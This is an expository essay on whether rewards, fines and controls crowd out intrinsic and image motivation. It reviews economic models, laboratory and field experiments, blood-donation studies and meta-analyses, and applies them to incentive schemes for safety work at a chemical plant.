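Suppose the manager offers a bonus of 3 when the cost is 8 and nothing when it is 4. On a hard round the trainee sees the bonus, concludes that the cost is 8, and works, because 5 + 3 = 8. Next month the manager asks him to do the same round without a bonus. He now expects to lose 3 by doing it, so he refuses. If she had never offered the bonus, he would have worked unpaid as long as he thought the chance of a hard round was at most one in four.

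The trainee's V is 5 throughout, so he cares as much as ever about the people the round protects. He is less willing to do the round unpaid, which makes this a case of crowding out, but only because he now knows how unpleasant it is. The manager has lost the free work she might have got from a trainee who thought the round was easier. A sensible remedy would be to make the round less unpleasant, since lecturing him about the importance of safety would not address his reason for refusing.

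The manager's policy in this example isn't stable, though. If the trainee took the lack of a bonus to mean that a round was easy, she could offer no bonus for a hard round and the trainee would still do it. Bénabou and Tirole note that their full model therefore has no pure-strategy equilibrium (one without any randomising) in which the bonus reveals the cost completely, so the manager must sometimes offer the same bonus for rounds with different costs.

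For instance, suppose a finished round is worth 6 to the manager, she can offer only a bonus of 3 or none, and the trainee's impression is right three times in four. In one equilibrium, she never offers the bonus for an easy round and offers it for eight hard rounds in nine. A trainee with a bad impression and no bonus then puts the chance of a hard round at one in four. His expected cost is exactly 5, so he is indifferent between working and not working, and he works a third of the time. This makes the manager indifferent about offering the bonus for a hard round. The absence of a bonus is now only moderately good news, but a bonus still means that the round is hard.

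### Trust, profit and the reasons for paying

Bénabou and Tirole call the mechanism in this example the trust effect. The manager pays because she doubts the trainee will be keen, and he infers that she has reason to. The effect depends on her not knowing his impression. If she could predict exactly how he would respond to each offer, her best bonus would no longer depend on what she alone knows, so he would learn nothing from it.

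A profitability effect arises when the manager's private knowledge changes how much she gains from a policy, even if effort stays the same. Suppose able engineers are worth much more to the plant when they make their own decisions, while weak ones are worth about the same either way. The manager will give the able ones more freedom, so an engineer who gets it can infer that she thinks he is able. He can draw a similar conclusion from a generous fixed salary, which benefits the manager most if the person receiving it is likely to succeed. With delegation, the trust effect works in the opposite direction, because a manager may also hand over control to encourage someone she doubts.

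A bonus can discourage people through what they infer from it only if the person offering it knows something they don't and is more willing to pay when the news is bad. Bénabou and Tirole think the need for private knowledge may explain why the hidden costs of rewards are less disputed among researchers for schools than for workplaces. Children know little about their own abilities, whereas firms often offer the same terms to everyone with the same job description, and much of what those terms reveal is already public. A points scheme that covers every engineer at the plant is closer to the workplace case.

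Managers are sometimes more willing to offer incentives when they think well of an employee or consider a task important. A company that promotes someone to lead a new project may add performance pay, and she can reasonably take the promotion and the pay as a vote of confidence. The same could easily happen in safety work. If managers start paying for fault reports because they have learned how bad a leak would be, engineers may conclude that the checks matter more than they had thought, and V could rise. If managers pay because nobody can stand doing the checks, engineers may infer that the work is unpleasant and be discouraged.

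It also matters whether the employer promises the reward in advance. An unexpected bonus after a good year can't have been an attempt to control that year's work, so the recipient may learn from it that someone noticed and valued what she did.

An experienced engineer probably knows more about the noisy pump than head office does. If so, she learns nothing about the work from a bonus and has no reason to think worse of it. The same may be true of AI developers and the regulators who score them. But a better-informed worker can mislead her employer. In *Self-Confidence and Social Interactions* (2000), Bénabou and Tirole show that people may belittle their own abilities so that others expect less of them or help them. Souvorov's *Addiction to Rewards* (2003) extends their later model to two periods and finds that a worker may hold back effort at first to look unmotivated and earn a bonus later.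 A manager who expects to stay is reluctant to start paying bonuses because she will have to continue, while one who will soon move on pays more freely. Souvorov compares the second manager to a grandparent who spoils a child and then goes home.

The model also gives reasons to interpret workplace evidence carefully. If managers pay most where the work is worst, an outsider who compares plants may find that people work less where bonuses are higher and wrongly conclude that the bonuses are the cause. But an incentive can do harm while it is still in force. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a teenager whose parents strictly forbid smoking. The threat of punishment deters him when they might catch him, but when they can't, the ban's only effect is to make him suspect that smoking is fun. An engineer whose employer fines her for skipping a tedious check might likewise be less inclined to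 do it on nights when nobody will know.

### Two projects, one bonus

Most experiments on rewards can't test this theory, because the experimenter hands out the money and participants can't tell what he wants or knows. In *Bad News*, Bremzen, Khokhlova and colleagues (2015) instead had participants with their own money at stake offer bonuses to other participants.

The participants were 156 students in Moscow, paired as worker and manager. A project was worth 30 to each of them if the worker chose high effort, which cost him either 15 or 45. The manager knew the cost and could offer a bonus of 20. The worker had a hint about the cost that was right 75 percent of the time. He also chose his effort on a second project, which had the same cost but belonged to him alone and carried no bonus. The bonus could therefore affect the second project only through what he inferred about the cost from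 the manager's offer.

In *Two experiments on the interaction of information, incentives and motivation*, Suvorov (2019) reports that managers offered a bonus 80 percent of the time when costs were high and 32 percent of the time when they were low. Suvorov, whose name is also spelled Souvorov, was one of the experimenters. The bonus raised workers' effort on the shared project but made them about 23 percentage points less likely to put effort into their own project. In a version where managers did not know the cost, the bonus had no substantial effect on workers' effort on their own project.

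This cleanly demonstrates that an incentive on one task can reduce effort on another task that it didn't reward. Effort substitution can't explain the result, because effort on one project didn't make the other harder. But the effect spread through a cost that the projects shared, and the workers would have had to believe that the projects were alike. Bénabou and Tirole similarly expect a child who is paid for maths homework to become wary of physics. Points for logging listed faults might make the trainee wary of inspection work in general, but they would give him little reason to think that investigating an odd noise is dull.

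The students also needed practice, since the effect on the worker's own project was small in the first ten rounds and much larger in the last ten, after they had repeatedly seen the true costs. Few employees get such quick and reliable feedback about their managers' reasons. "Effort" in this game was also a choice with a price, so the experiment tests what people infer about a task and doesn't show whether their concern for others can fall.

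### What the boss thinks, and what everyone else does

An experienced engineer who learns nothing new about her work from a bonus may still learn something about the person offering it. *Pride and Prejudice* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2008) models people who want esteem but care more about some people's esteem than others'. When a boss uses controls or performance pay, they take it as a sign that he isn't worth impressing, so they stop trying. The same model can explain why high pay without conditions motivates people, and why they work harder for a boss who believes in the organisation's mission. This effect differs from image motivation, where the reward obscures a person's own good motives.

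In Sliwka's 2007 model, some employees are decent, some are selfish, and others do whatever they think most people do. If the manager has a better idea of the mix, this last group takes strict incentives as a sign that many of their colleagues are selfish, and acts selfishly too. They draw the opposite conclusion from a manager who relies on trust. This could matter for a metric that covers the whole plant. Such a metric reveals little about any one engineer, but even an engineer who knows everything about the pump may not know how people on other shifts behave, and she may well take the metric as a sign that they have been skipping their checks.

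Abraham and Krcal (2026), in *(De)Motivational Effects of Feeling (Dis)Trusted*, separated distrust from pay and control. They put 452 participants into firms of one manager and two employees. Each employee had a fixed wage and 40 "work hours" to keep or send to the manager. One employee's hours were worth five times as much to the manager as the other's. In some firms the manager chose which employee this would be after reading the employees' answers to four personality questions, and in the others a random device chose. The choice did not affect what either employee earned.

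Employees whose manager had deliberately given them the smaller role sent 9.42 hours on average, compared with 16.36 for those who got it by chance. Deliberate selection for the larger role had no clear benefit, with those employees sending 26.17 hours, compared with 23.97 for those who got it by chance. Distrust therefore had a larger effect than trust, although the study was too small to rule out a modest gain from trust.

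The employees weren't told that the manager had to favour one of them, which probably made the choice seem more insulting than it was. Those passed over also said the manager expected less of them, and they reported feeling worse. But they answered after deciding how many hours to send, so they may have been justifying themselves. Managers' total earnings were about the same under both methods.

### The cost of a minimum

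The best-known experiment on distrust is in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). An agent starts with 120 points and a principal with none. The principal receives two points for every point the agent gives up. Before the agent chooses how much to give, the principal can require a minimum or leave the amount entirely to the agent.

The lowest minimum reduced giving the most. When the principal imposed a minimum of 5 points, agents gave 12.2 on average, compared with 25.1 when she didn't. When the minimum was 10, they gave 17.5 with it and 23.0 without it. At 20 the gap almost disappeared, at 25.4 and 26.7, because the rule forced the least generous agents to give much more. Most of the agents who reacted badly to the minimum said they had taken it as a sign of distrust.

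The agents had a single number to choose and knew exactly what each point cost them, so neither effort substitution nor bad news about the task can explain the drop. It may still have been retaliation, since an agent who gave less hurt only the principal who had just distrusted him. An engineer who ignores the pump because she resents her manager mainly endangers people who had nothing to do with the rule, so she may well be unwilling to do it.

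Later work limits how far the result extends. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the evidence on the size of these hidden costs as mixed across countries. In other laboratory experiments, the loss was smaller when a chief executive, rather than a direct supervisor, imposed the control, and it disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides.

Outside the laboratory, *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little support for harmful effects of control. Workers returned kindness, but they worked hardest when their rewards depended on results. People in an ordinary job may expect some checking and learn little about their employer from being checked.

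Control surprises workers more when it is introduced partway through a job. Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control?*, introduced control into an existing work relationship on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. Performance fell, mainly on challenging tasks and mainly among workers who had shown that they cared about more than money. It did not change on simple tasks.

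## How rewards and scores blur the motive behind good work

A bonus can also change what other people think of the person who earns it. When the plant engineer stays an extra hour to listen to a pump, the rest of her shift can see that she cares, because she has no other obvious reason to stay. If the plant paid her for the hour, they couldn't be so sure, since she might want the money. If she had stayed partly because she liked their good opinion, she would now have less reason to stay.

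*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models a person who knows her own motives while everyone else has to guess them. As a result, when a reward would be enough to explain what she did, people give her inner motives less credit. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model required a boss who knew more about the job than the worker did, but voters and blood donors are seldom in that position.

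People seem to care who is watching. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study of Switzerland's switch to postal voting, which made voting easier but kept neighbours from seeing who voted. Overall turnout didn't rise, and in small communes it fell.

### What an act reveals about its motive

In the model, a person chooses how much to contribute to a good cause, a. Her contribution costs her ka²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last, and k sets how quickly the cost climbs. She cares about the cause, and v_a is the value she puts on each unit for its own sake. She also receives a reward of y per unit, and v_y is how much she values money. Finally, she wants a good reputation. The strength of her wish to look concerned is μ_a, and the strength of her wish not to look greedy is μ_y. Her best choice is

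a = (v_a + v_y·y)/k + μ_a·ρ(y) − μ_y·χ(y)

The fraction combines her concern with the price effect, and the rest is image motivation. Other people can see a and y but not v_a or v_y, so they have to estimate her concern and her greed. ρ(y) measures how far they raise their estimate of her concern when she contributes a little more, and χ(y) measures the same for her greed.

Suppose that concern and love of money both follow bell curves across the population, and that one is no guide to the other. Then

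ρ(y) = 1/(1 + θ²y²) and χ(y) = θ²y/(1 + θ²y²)

where θ is the spread of people's love of money divided by the spread of their concern. Without a reward, people who contribute more must care more, so the act reveals a person's concern exactly and ρ is 1. With a reward, some people contribute more because they like money more. The share of the variation that still comes from concern is ρ, and it shrinks as the reward grows. A fine for skipping a check has the same effect as a reward for doing it, because people may then do the check just to avoid the fine.

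If the people who care most also like money most, ρ falls faster. If they like money least, ρ falls more slowly or may rise, so a plant whose most conscientious engineers have little interest in money is at less risk.

Averaging over everyone, a slightly larger reward reduces contributions when

v̄_y/k < μ_a·2θ²y/(1 + θ²y²)² + μ_y·θ²(1 − θ²y²)/(1 + θ²y²)²

Here v̄_y is the average value people put on money. The left side is the price effect, and the right side is the loss of image motivation.

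### A reward that has to reach 12.6

In one example, Bénabou and Tirole set average concern at 4, the average value of money at 1, k at 1 and θ at 0.2. They assume that everyone badly wants to look concerned (μ_a = 14.6) and that nobody minds looking greedy (μ_y = 0). The average contribution is then 4 + y + 14.6·ρ(y).

| Reward (y) | Concern and pay (4 + y) | ρ(y) | Image motivation (14.6·ρ) | Average contribution |
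|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.96 | 14.0 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.50 | 7.3 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.20 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| 12.6 | 16.6 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 18.6 |

A small reward increases contributions slightly. Above a reward of about 2, people contribute less than they would without one, and contributions are lowest, at about 15.9, when the reward is near 6.7. They return to 18.6 only when the reward reaches about 12.6. An employer who can't afford that much should offer very little or nothing.

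The example depends on people caring a great deal about their image. This concern accounts for nearly four-fifths of what they contribute without a reward. With the other numbers unchanged, raising the reward never reduces contributions if μ_a is below about 7.7. For values up to 10, contributions with a reward never fall below their level without one.

Small rewards become riskier when people also mind looking greedy. In the model, the first small reward reduces contributions if μ_y·θ² is larger than v̄_y/k. In the example, μ_y would have to be above 25, but only above 0.25 if people differed twice as much in their love of money as in their concern (θ = 2). Contributing can look greedy only if it brings a profit, and Bénabou and Tirole point out that the profit starts only when the reward covers the value of a person's time. If the engineer's hour is worth $60 to her, a $5 voucher clearly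 isn't why she stayed, but a bonus of about $60 might be. A token payment may therefore be fairly harmless here, whereas Frey's account suggested it could be the worst choice.

Her concern for the cause, v_a, never changes in this model. If the audience is other people, she loses only the motivation that came from their opinion, and that motivation returns as soon as the reward ends, because ρ goes back to 1. In slides on the paper, Bénabou and Tirole contrast this immediate effect with their earlier mechanism, which discourages people from taking up the task again later. Removing a metric and watching what happens would therefore not show whether people had lost image motivation or shifted their effort.

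A better test is to vary whether other people are watching. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009) compared people who did good in public with people who did it in private, and found that payment was less effective in public. If payment had only weakened people's private concern, it should have done about as much damage when nobody was watching.

### When the audience is oneself

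The same equations can describe someone judging herself. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people remember what they did better than why they did it, so they later infer what sort of person they are from their past behaviour. An engineer who stayed late without reward can conclude that she takes safety seriously, but she may be less sure if she earned points for it. Self-respect is part of intrinsic motivation as defined here, so this effect is crowding out in the full sense, and it could happen with nobody else around.

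In one experiment, participants could choose not to find out how their decisions affected others. Many who would otherwise have been generous chose not to know, and then acted selfishly. This fits the idea that people protect their view of themselves, but it doesn't show that rewards damage that view. The self-image explanation is also hard to test, because people can still judge themselves when researchers remove the audience.

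### Publicity and suspicion

Instead of offering money, a manager could publish a list of the most careful engineers. In the model, publicity multiplies μ_a and μ_y by a factor x, which gives people who want to look concerned more reason to contribute. But observers know that some people care about their image more than others do. The more public the list, the more they suspect that the people at the top wanted the recognition. When publicity is already high, the motivation it provides grows only with the cube root of x, so eight times the publicity doubles the motivation. Public safety ratings of AI companies could meet the same suspicion.

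Refusing a reward can look just as calculated. An engineer who publicly returns her bonus may be indifferent to money, or she may only want to appear so. Bénabou and Tirole show that, for this reason, people may never turn down a reward, even when others would see the refusal.

### Ordinary duties and unusual care

Incentives can also strengthen image motivation, depending on how common the good behaviour is and how concern varies across the population. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish the honour of doing something good from the stigma of not doing it. Suppose concern runs from 0 to 1 and most people are near the top. Someone who skips a check that 36 percent of the staff do is in the majority, but if 96 percent do it, she is among the few who care least. With one distribution they use, the gap in average concern between those who do the check and those who don't widens from 0.37 to 0.56. A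 bonus or fine that gets a few more people to do the check therefore puts more social pressure on the rest.

If most people are near the bottom of the scale instead, the effect reverses. As the behaviour spreads from 4 percent of people to 64 percent, the gap narrows from 0.56 to 0.37. Doing it then sets people apart less, which cancels part of the bonus's effect.

Nearly everyone at a decent plant completes required tests, and skipping one is embarrassing. Few engineers stay an extra hour to investigate an odd noise, and one who goes home can always say she didn't hear it. In the model, believable excuses like hers reduce stigma, so honour matters more. Incentives should therefore work better for routine duties than for unusual care, even if a manager could measure both equally well.

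Bénabou and Tirole model one activity at a time, but their reasoning has implications for a plant that scores only some work. An hour at the pump earns no points, so colleagues who know the scheme can still take it as a sign of concern. An engineer who wants to show concern might even spend more time there, since logging listed faults is no longer much evidence of it. But a distant manager who can't tell scored from unscored work, and knows only that the engineer stayed late, may assume she was collecting points. The engineer then loses credit for work the scheme never rewarded, which could discourage that work too.

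### Fifty kronor for blood

The theory's best-known support comes from a blood-donation experiment by Mellström and Johannesson. A nurse introduced blood donation to students in Gothenburg who were not already donors, and the researchers divided them at random among three rooms. In each room, the students read a different offer for taking the health examination required of new donors. The payment was 50 kronor, or about $7. Students who declined left the room, while those who accepted stayed to fill in a form and then took a bus to the hospital. The experiment was a good setting for image motivation because classmates could see who had agreed.

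| Offer | Men who agreed | Women who agreed | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 10 of 35 (29%) | 28 of 54 (52%) | 38 of 89 (43%) |
| 50 kronor | 13 of 35 (37%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 28 of 85 (33%) |
| 50 kronor, to keep or give to a children's cancer charity | 13 of 39 (33%) | 26 of 49 (53%) | 39 of 88 (44%) |

Bénabou and Tirole think the pattern fits their model if women care more than men about being seen as compassionate. Women would then volunteer more when unpaid and react more strongly to payment. The charity option would again let them show that they weren't doing it for the money. Mellström and Johannesson add that Frey's account can't easily explain why the option made a difference, since anyone who took the 50 kronor could have given it away.

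But a collecting box for children with cancer also gives people another reason to say yes, so it may have offset the harm done by payment without undoing it. None of the students who declined in the payment room said the money was their reason, but people who want to look generous would be unlikely to admit that it was.

The study was also small, and the drop from 43 to 33 percent among all students could easily be chance. The drop among women was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.024) but only marginally so after adjusting for field of study (p = 0.062), and the researchers hadn't planned to compare men and women.

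### Rewards at real blood drives

Much larger studies of real donors suggest the opposite. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, used data from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them further, without raising the share of donors who were ineligible to give. In a blog post on this and similar research, Macis reports that 18 of 19 rewards, ranging from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work, raised donations. The exception was a free cholesterol test, which had been among the most popular rewards when researchers asked people what they would like.

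This is closer to the inconclusive result of Niza and colleagues than it looks. Their estimate of 22 percent higher odds used the $5 gift from a trial that also offered larger ones. Using that trial's $15 gift instead raised the estimate to 85 percent higher odds, which still wasn't statistically significant.

A substantial part of the increase in the Red Cross figures came from donors who left neighbouring drives that offered no reward, which is a version of effort substitution. An organiser who counted only the donors at her own drive would have overestimated how much extra blood the reward produced.

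There is also some evidence on what happens after rewards end, which Niza and colleagues had found missing. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, Goette and Stutzer offered rewards to some of more than 10,000 previous donors over three months. Lottery tickets raised donations, especially among the less motivated, and donations didn't fall below normal afterwards. But in *Rewarding Altruism?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found that donors who had received a surprise reward were less likely to donate later than donors who had received nothing. The researchers suggest that the surprise harmed some people's intrinsic motivation. The image model doesn't easily explain this, because a reward nobody expected can't have been the reason for giving. Perhaps some donors came to expect another gift and were disappointed.

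Other programmes try to reward donors without making them look paid. *Matching-Gift Incentives and Blood Donation* (Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at 344 blood drives in Granada, Spain, with 21,888 participants. Pledging a gift to children in developing countries for each attempt to donate raised donation rates by about 5 percent. In China, some provinces give frequent donors privileges such as free bus travel and hospital consultations. *Findings from China show promise and could be applied in other countries*, a BMJ Group press release from January 2026, reports that donations were 3.5 percent higher after two years of these privileges and 7.7 percent higher after five. The study was observational, and there is very little evidence for the five-year figure because only one of the three provinces had used the system that long by the time the data ended.

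Macis suggests several reasons why real blood drives differ from the earlier experiments. The donors didn't know that researchers were studying them, so they may have worried less about how they looked. The organisers presented the rewards as gifts and offered them for turning up, whether or not people gave blood. The image model can explain why such gifts do little harm. A T-shirt is cheap, and people don't differ much in how badly they want one, so hardly anyone would suspect a donor of giving blood to get it.

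That can't be the whole explanation, because a paid day off is not a token and the more valuable rewards worked better. In *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues found in a large trial in Argentina that only the more valuable economic rewards raised donations, while social incentives did not. The most likely explanation is that most blood donors care less about their image than the worked example assumes. The drop among the Swedish women may have been partly chance, or such a drop may occur only when newcomers have to decide about cash in front of their classmates.

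An engineer under a points scheme resembles the Swedish students in that her colleagues know what the plant pays for and can see much of what she does. But they have worked with her for years and probably formed their opinion of her long before the scheme began, so one bonus is unlikely to change it much. A new recruit's reputation is more at risk, because her colleagues have little else to judge her by.

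## How large and how reliable the effect is in experiments

Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how rewards affect motivation, and they have argued about the results since Deci published the first ones in 1971. They disagree partly because the experiments measure two different things. In some, like Deci's puzzle experiments, the researcher withdraws the reward and measures how much of the task people do in their free time. In others, the researcher measures how well people perform while the reward is still in force. A bonus can easily improve performance while it is in force and still reduce what people do in their free time after it ends, because performance under a bonus includes the price effect.

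### The dispute over free time

Psychologists tried to settle the question with meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. Frey and Jegen list three early ones, of 45, 20 and 50 studies, that broadly supported the idea that rewards undermine motivation when people find them controlling. But in 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce of the University of Alberta did their own meta-analysis and concluded that rewards did limited harm, which teachers and managers could easily prevent. Many scholars seem to have taken this to mean that crowding out didn't exist.

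Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) replied with 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. Rewards for simply working on a task reduced the free time people later spent on it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for completing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. An effect of 0.40 means that if someone picked one rewarded and one unrewarded participant at random, the rewarded one would have spent less free time on the task about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if rewards had no effect. A manager would struggle to notice such a difference in one engineer, but it could matter across a large staff.

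Self-reported interest fell by much less, 0.15 for the first kind of reward and 0.17 for the second. An attitude survey might therefore miss most of a loss that shows up in behaviour. Alternatively, behaviour in free time may reflect more than interest, since someone can enjoy a puzzle as much as before and still feel that her job ended when the payments stopped.

The two sides also disagreed about which experiments to count. Deci and his colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had excluded nearly 20 percent of the relevant studies as outliers, compared some groups with the wrong controls, and included dull tasks that nobody wanted to do anyway. Deci, Koestner and Ryan repeated these criticisms for educators in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001). Cameron, Banko and Pierce responded in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001)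 with a new analysis that separated dull tasks from interesting ones. On dull tasks, rewards increased free-time activity. On interesting tasks, praise helped, but rewards did harm if they were tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance.

By then both sides had found that promising people money for an interesting task, with little regard to how well they do it, tends to reduce their interest. They still disagreed about rewards for good performance, which Cameron and her co-authors found harmless or even helpful. This disagreement complicates the design of safety metrics, because many of them reward a level of performance. In the chemical plant's scheme, the points for each logged fault most resemble a reward for completing a task, for which Deci's group found the larger effect. The year-end ranking is a reward for performance, and the effect of such rewards is disputed.

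The favorable results for dull tasks may not apply to safety either. The engineer rereads logs out of duty, and these experiments didn't test how rewards affect that kind of motive.

*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), by the economists Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes, surveys fifty experiments on incentives and concern for others, many of them games in which players could contribute to a common fund or treat a partner fairly. It reports both crowding out and crowding in, with crowding out more common. The main weakness of these experiments, including Falk and Kosfeld's on minimum contributions, is that the players are usually strangers with little reason to care about each other once they leave the room.

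### Performance while the reward is in force

Most psychological meta-analyses of performance find that incentives improve it. *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014) pooled 146 studies with 31,861 participants. Individual incentives raised performance by 0.32 standard deviations on average, and team incentives also raised it.

Meta-analyses disagree about whether financial incentives help or harm performance on interesting tasks, where people have some intrinsic motivation to lose. In 2010 Antoinette Weibel, Katja Rost and Margit Osterloh pooled about 46 studies and found that incentives reduced performance on such tasks. If so, crowding out is often strong enough to outweigh the price effect, which is a much bolder claim than Deci's. Kim, Gerhart and Fang (2022), in *Do Financial Incentives Help or Harm Performance in Interesting Tasks?*, contrast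 this with a 1998 meta-analysis by Jenkins and colleagues, which found a benefit even on interesting tasks. Kim and colleagues calculated that benefit as a large 0.79 standard deviations, and their own meta-analysis also found a positive effect.

Results differ this much partly because researchers have to judge which tasks are interesting. People differ in what they enjoy, and reclassifying a few studies could change the answer. A positive result also doesn't rule out a fall in motivation, because it shows only that the price effect was larger.

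*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not they had an incentive, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. Intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of their work, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance less strongly when the incentive depended directly on performance. That resembles crowding out but isn't quite the same, because a bonus that gets everyone working hard will make keen and indifferent people perform more alike, even if the keen ones are as keen as before.

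The evidence is mixed on whether incentives increase quantity at the expense of quality. Garbers and Konradt found that incentives had a larger effect on quality (0.39) than on quantity (0.28). A likely explanation is that experiments test kinds of quality that researchers can measure and often reward. The quality of an engineer's hour at the pump is harder to measure, and these averages are weak evidence about it.

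### Missing results and small samples

The average of a hundred studies can mislead if researchers published only the ones that came out as they expected. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, tested for this in economics. They collected 1,568 estimates from 44 studies of incentives for everything from school grades to blood donation. To compare them, they converted each one into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

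r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of how imprecise the estimate is), and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations. An estimate with t = 2 and df = 400 comes to about 0.1.

If nothing is missing, small, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the same average as large, precise ones. But if disappointing small studies stayed in a drawer, the ones that remain will show bigger effects. Cala and colleagues therefore fitted the line

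r = r₀ + γ·SE

where SE is the standard error of each estimate, γ measures the bias, and r₀ is the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. The simple average was 0.046. Depending on the method, r₀ came out between 0.014 and 0.035, and most of the more elaborate corrections also gave about 0.02. One of these implied that significant positive results were almost three times as likely to reach print as insignificant ones.

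An effect of 0.02 is practically zero. It is very roughly 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 in Garbers and Konradt. After correction, only laboratory experiments still showed a clear benefit, and it was just 0.07.

The averages for different kinds of experiment, before any correction, don't fit crowding theory very well:

| Kind of experiment | Estimates | Average effect (partial correlation) |
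|---|---|---|
| Appealing task | 755 | 0.069 |
| Unappealing task | 813 | 0.025 |
| Larger reward | 863 | 0.038 |
| Smaller reward | 705 | 0.056 |
| Performance measured by quantity | 1,101 | 0.043 |
| Performance measured by quality | 467 | 0.054 |
| Laboratory | 366 | 0.091 |
| Field | 1,202 | 0.033 |
| Students | 957 | 0.038 |
| Employees | 113 | 0.065 |

Rewards worked slightly better on appealing tasks here, although they should work worse on them if rewards crowd out enjoyment. Larger rewards worked no better than smaller ones, which is hard to reconcile with standard economics and with the advice to pay well or not at all. That advice comes from experiments by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. In the laboratory, people on low performance pay did worse than unpaid people, and people on high pay did better. But when students collected money for charity, the unpaid group raised the most,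 followed by the high-pay group and then the low-pay group.

Some experiments may find a result near zero because the price effect and crowding out cancel each other, but it would be a coincidence if they cancelled in nearly every setting. Cala and colleagues suggest other reasons, including that thinking about a reward distracts people from the work and that noisy measures of performance hide real effects. They can't fully explain why psychologists find larger benefits. They point out that psychologists rely on the laboratory, where incentives seem to work better, but Garbers and Konradt found slightly larger effects in the field.

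Cala and colleagues add that none of the psychological meta-analyses corrected for publication bias. Economists tend to expect incentives to work, so their unpublished studies are probably the ones in which incentives failed. Psychologists who study crowding out tend to expect rewards to undermine motivation, so their unpublished studies could well be the ones in which rewards did no harm.

Small samples make the size of the effect harder to estimate. In a review of 82 papers on pay and enjoyable tasks, the economists Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce found a median of 15 people per group. With two groups of 15, a difference has to reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were the 0.40 that Deci's group reported, fewer than one in five such experiments would detect it, and those that did would make it look nearly twice as large. Both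 sides of the old dispute found the effect under some conditions, but its true size could be well below 0.40.

### Fines for late parents

The day-care fine mentioned earlier comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), probably the most famous experiment in this field. It took place in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents were late a teacher had to stay with the child. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. At the start of the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The other four centres introduced no fine.

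Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at the six centres roughly doubled. In the seventeenth week the centres dropped the fine without explanation, and lateness stayed high until the study ended in week 20. There was no such rise at the centres that never had a fine.

Effort substitution is an unlikely explanation, since the centres measured and fined the same thing, lateness. The price effect should have made parents more punctual. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may once have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. When the fine ended, they still treated it as a service, now a free one. Alternatively, parents may have learned from the small fine that the centre tolerated lateness more than they had feared, and they couldn't unlearn this when the fine ended.

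Only the first explanation involves a loss of concern for the teacher. The second is closer to Bénabou and Tirole's idea that an incentive reveals what the person offering it knows. Both suggest that a small penalty for a missed safety check could be worse than none. But under the second, a penalty large enough to show that the employer takes the matter seriously should be better than none. The researchers followed the parents for only four weeks after the fine ended, which is too short to support Frey and Jegen's conclusion that it permanently destroyed the parents' motivation.

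A safety engineer may also be slower than a parent to see a fine as permission. Collecting a child on time is a courtesy to the staff, whereas an engineer who skips a check fails at her own job, by standards she has probably held for years.

### Paying people to taste cookies

In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce set out to repeat Deci's type of experiment with better measurements. They found that none of more than 100 earlier tests reported time spent, output and productivity together. These measures can lead to different conclusions. If someone spends less time on puzzles after the payments stop but solves just as many, a researcher who looks only at time will conclude that pay did harm, even though output didn't fall.

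In *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, an interview with Madrian, Esteves-Sorenson describes an experiment in which researchers recruited people to taste and rate cookies. It looked like ordinary market research, so the tasters didn't know they were in a study. They volunteered for no pay, only more cookies at the end, so the researchers could assume they liked the task. At the start of the first session, one group learned they would get 75 cents for every cookie they rated. At the start of the second, they learned the payments had ended. A control group never received any money.

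While the payments lasted, the paid group rated 62 percent more cookies than the control group and worked 29 percent faster. In the second session, without pay, they still rated slightly more cookies and worked faster. They spent a little less time on the task, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A third group knew from the beginning that only the first session would be paid, and their performance didn't suffer either.

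The only bad sign was that the first group, after losing their pay, seemed to fill in the ratings more carelessly than the control group did. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce treat this evidence as speculative and think the tasters may have been annoyed about the money. Alternatively, paying by the cookie taught people to work fast, and they may have kept the habit when speed no longer earned them anything. Either way, a supervisor who only counted cookies would have missed the carelessness. In a safety department, the equivalent would be staff who still complete every inspection after a bonus ends but look less closely.

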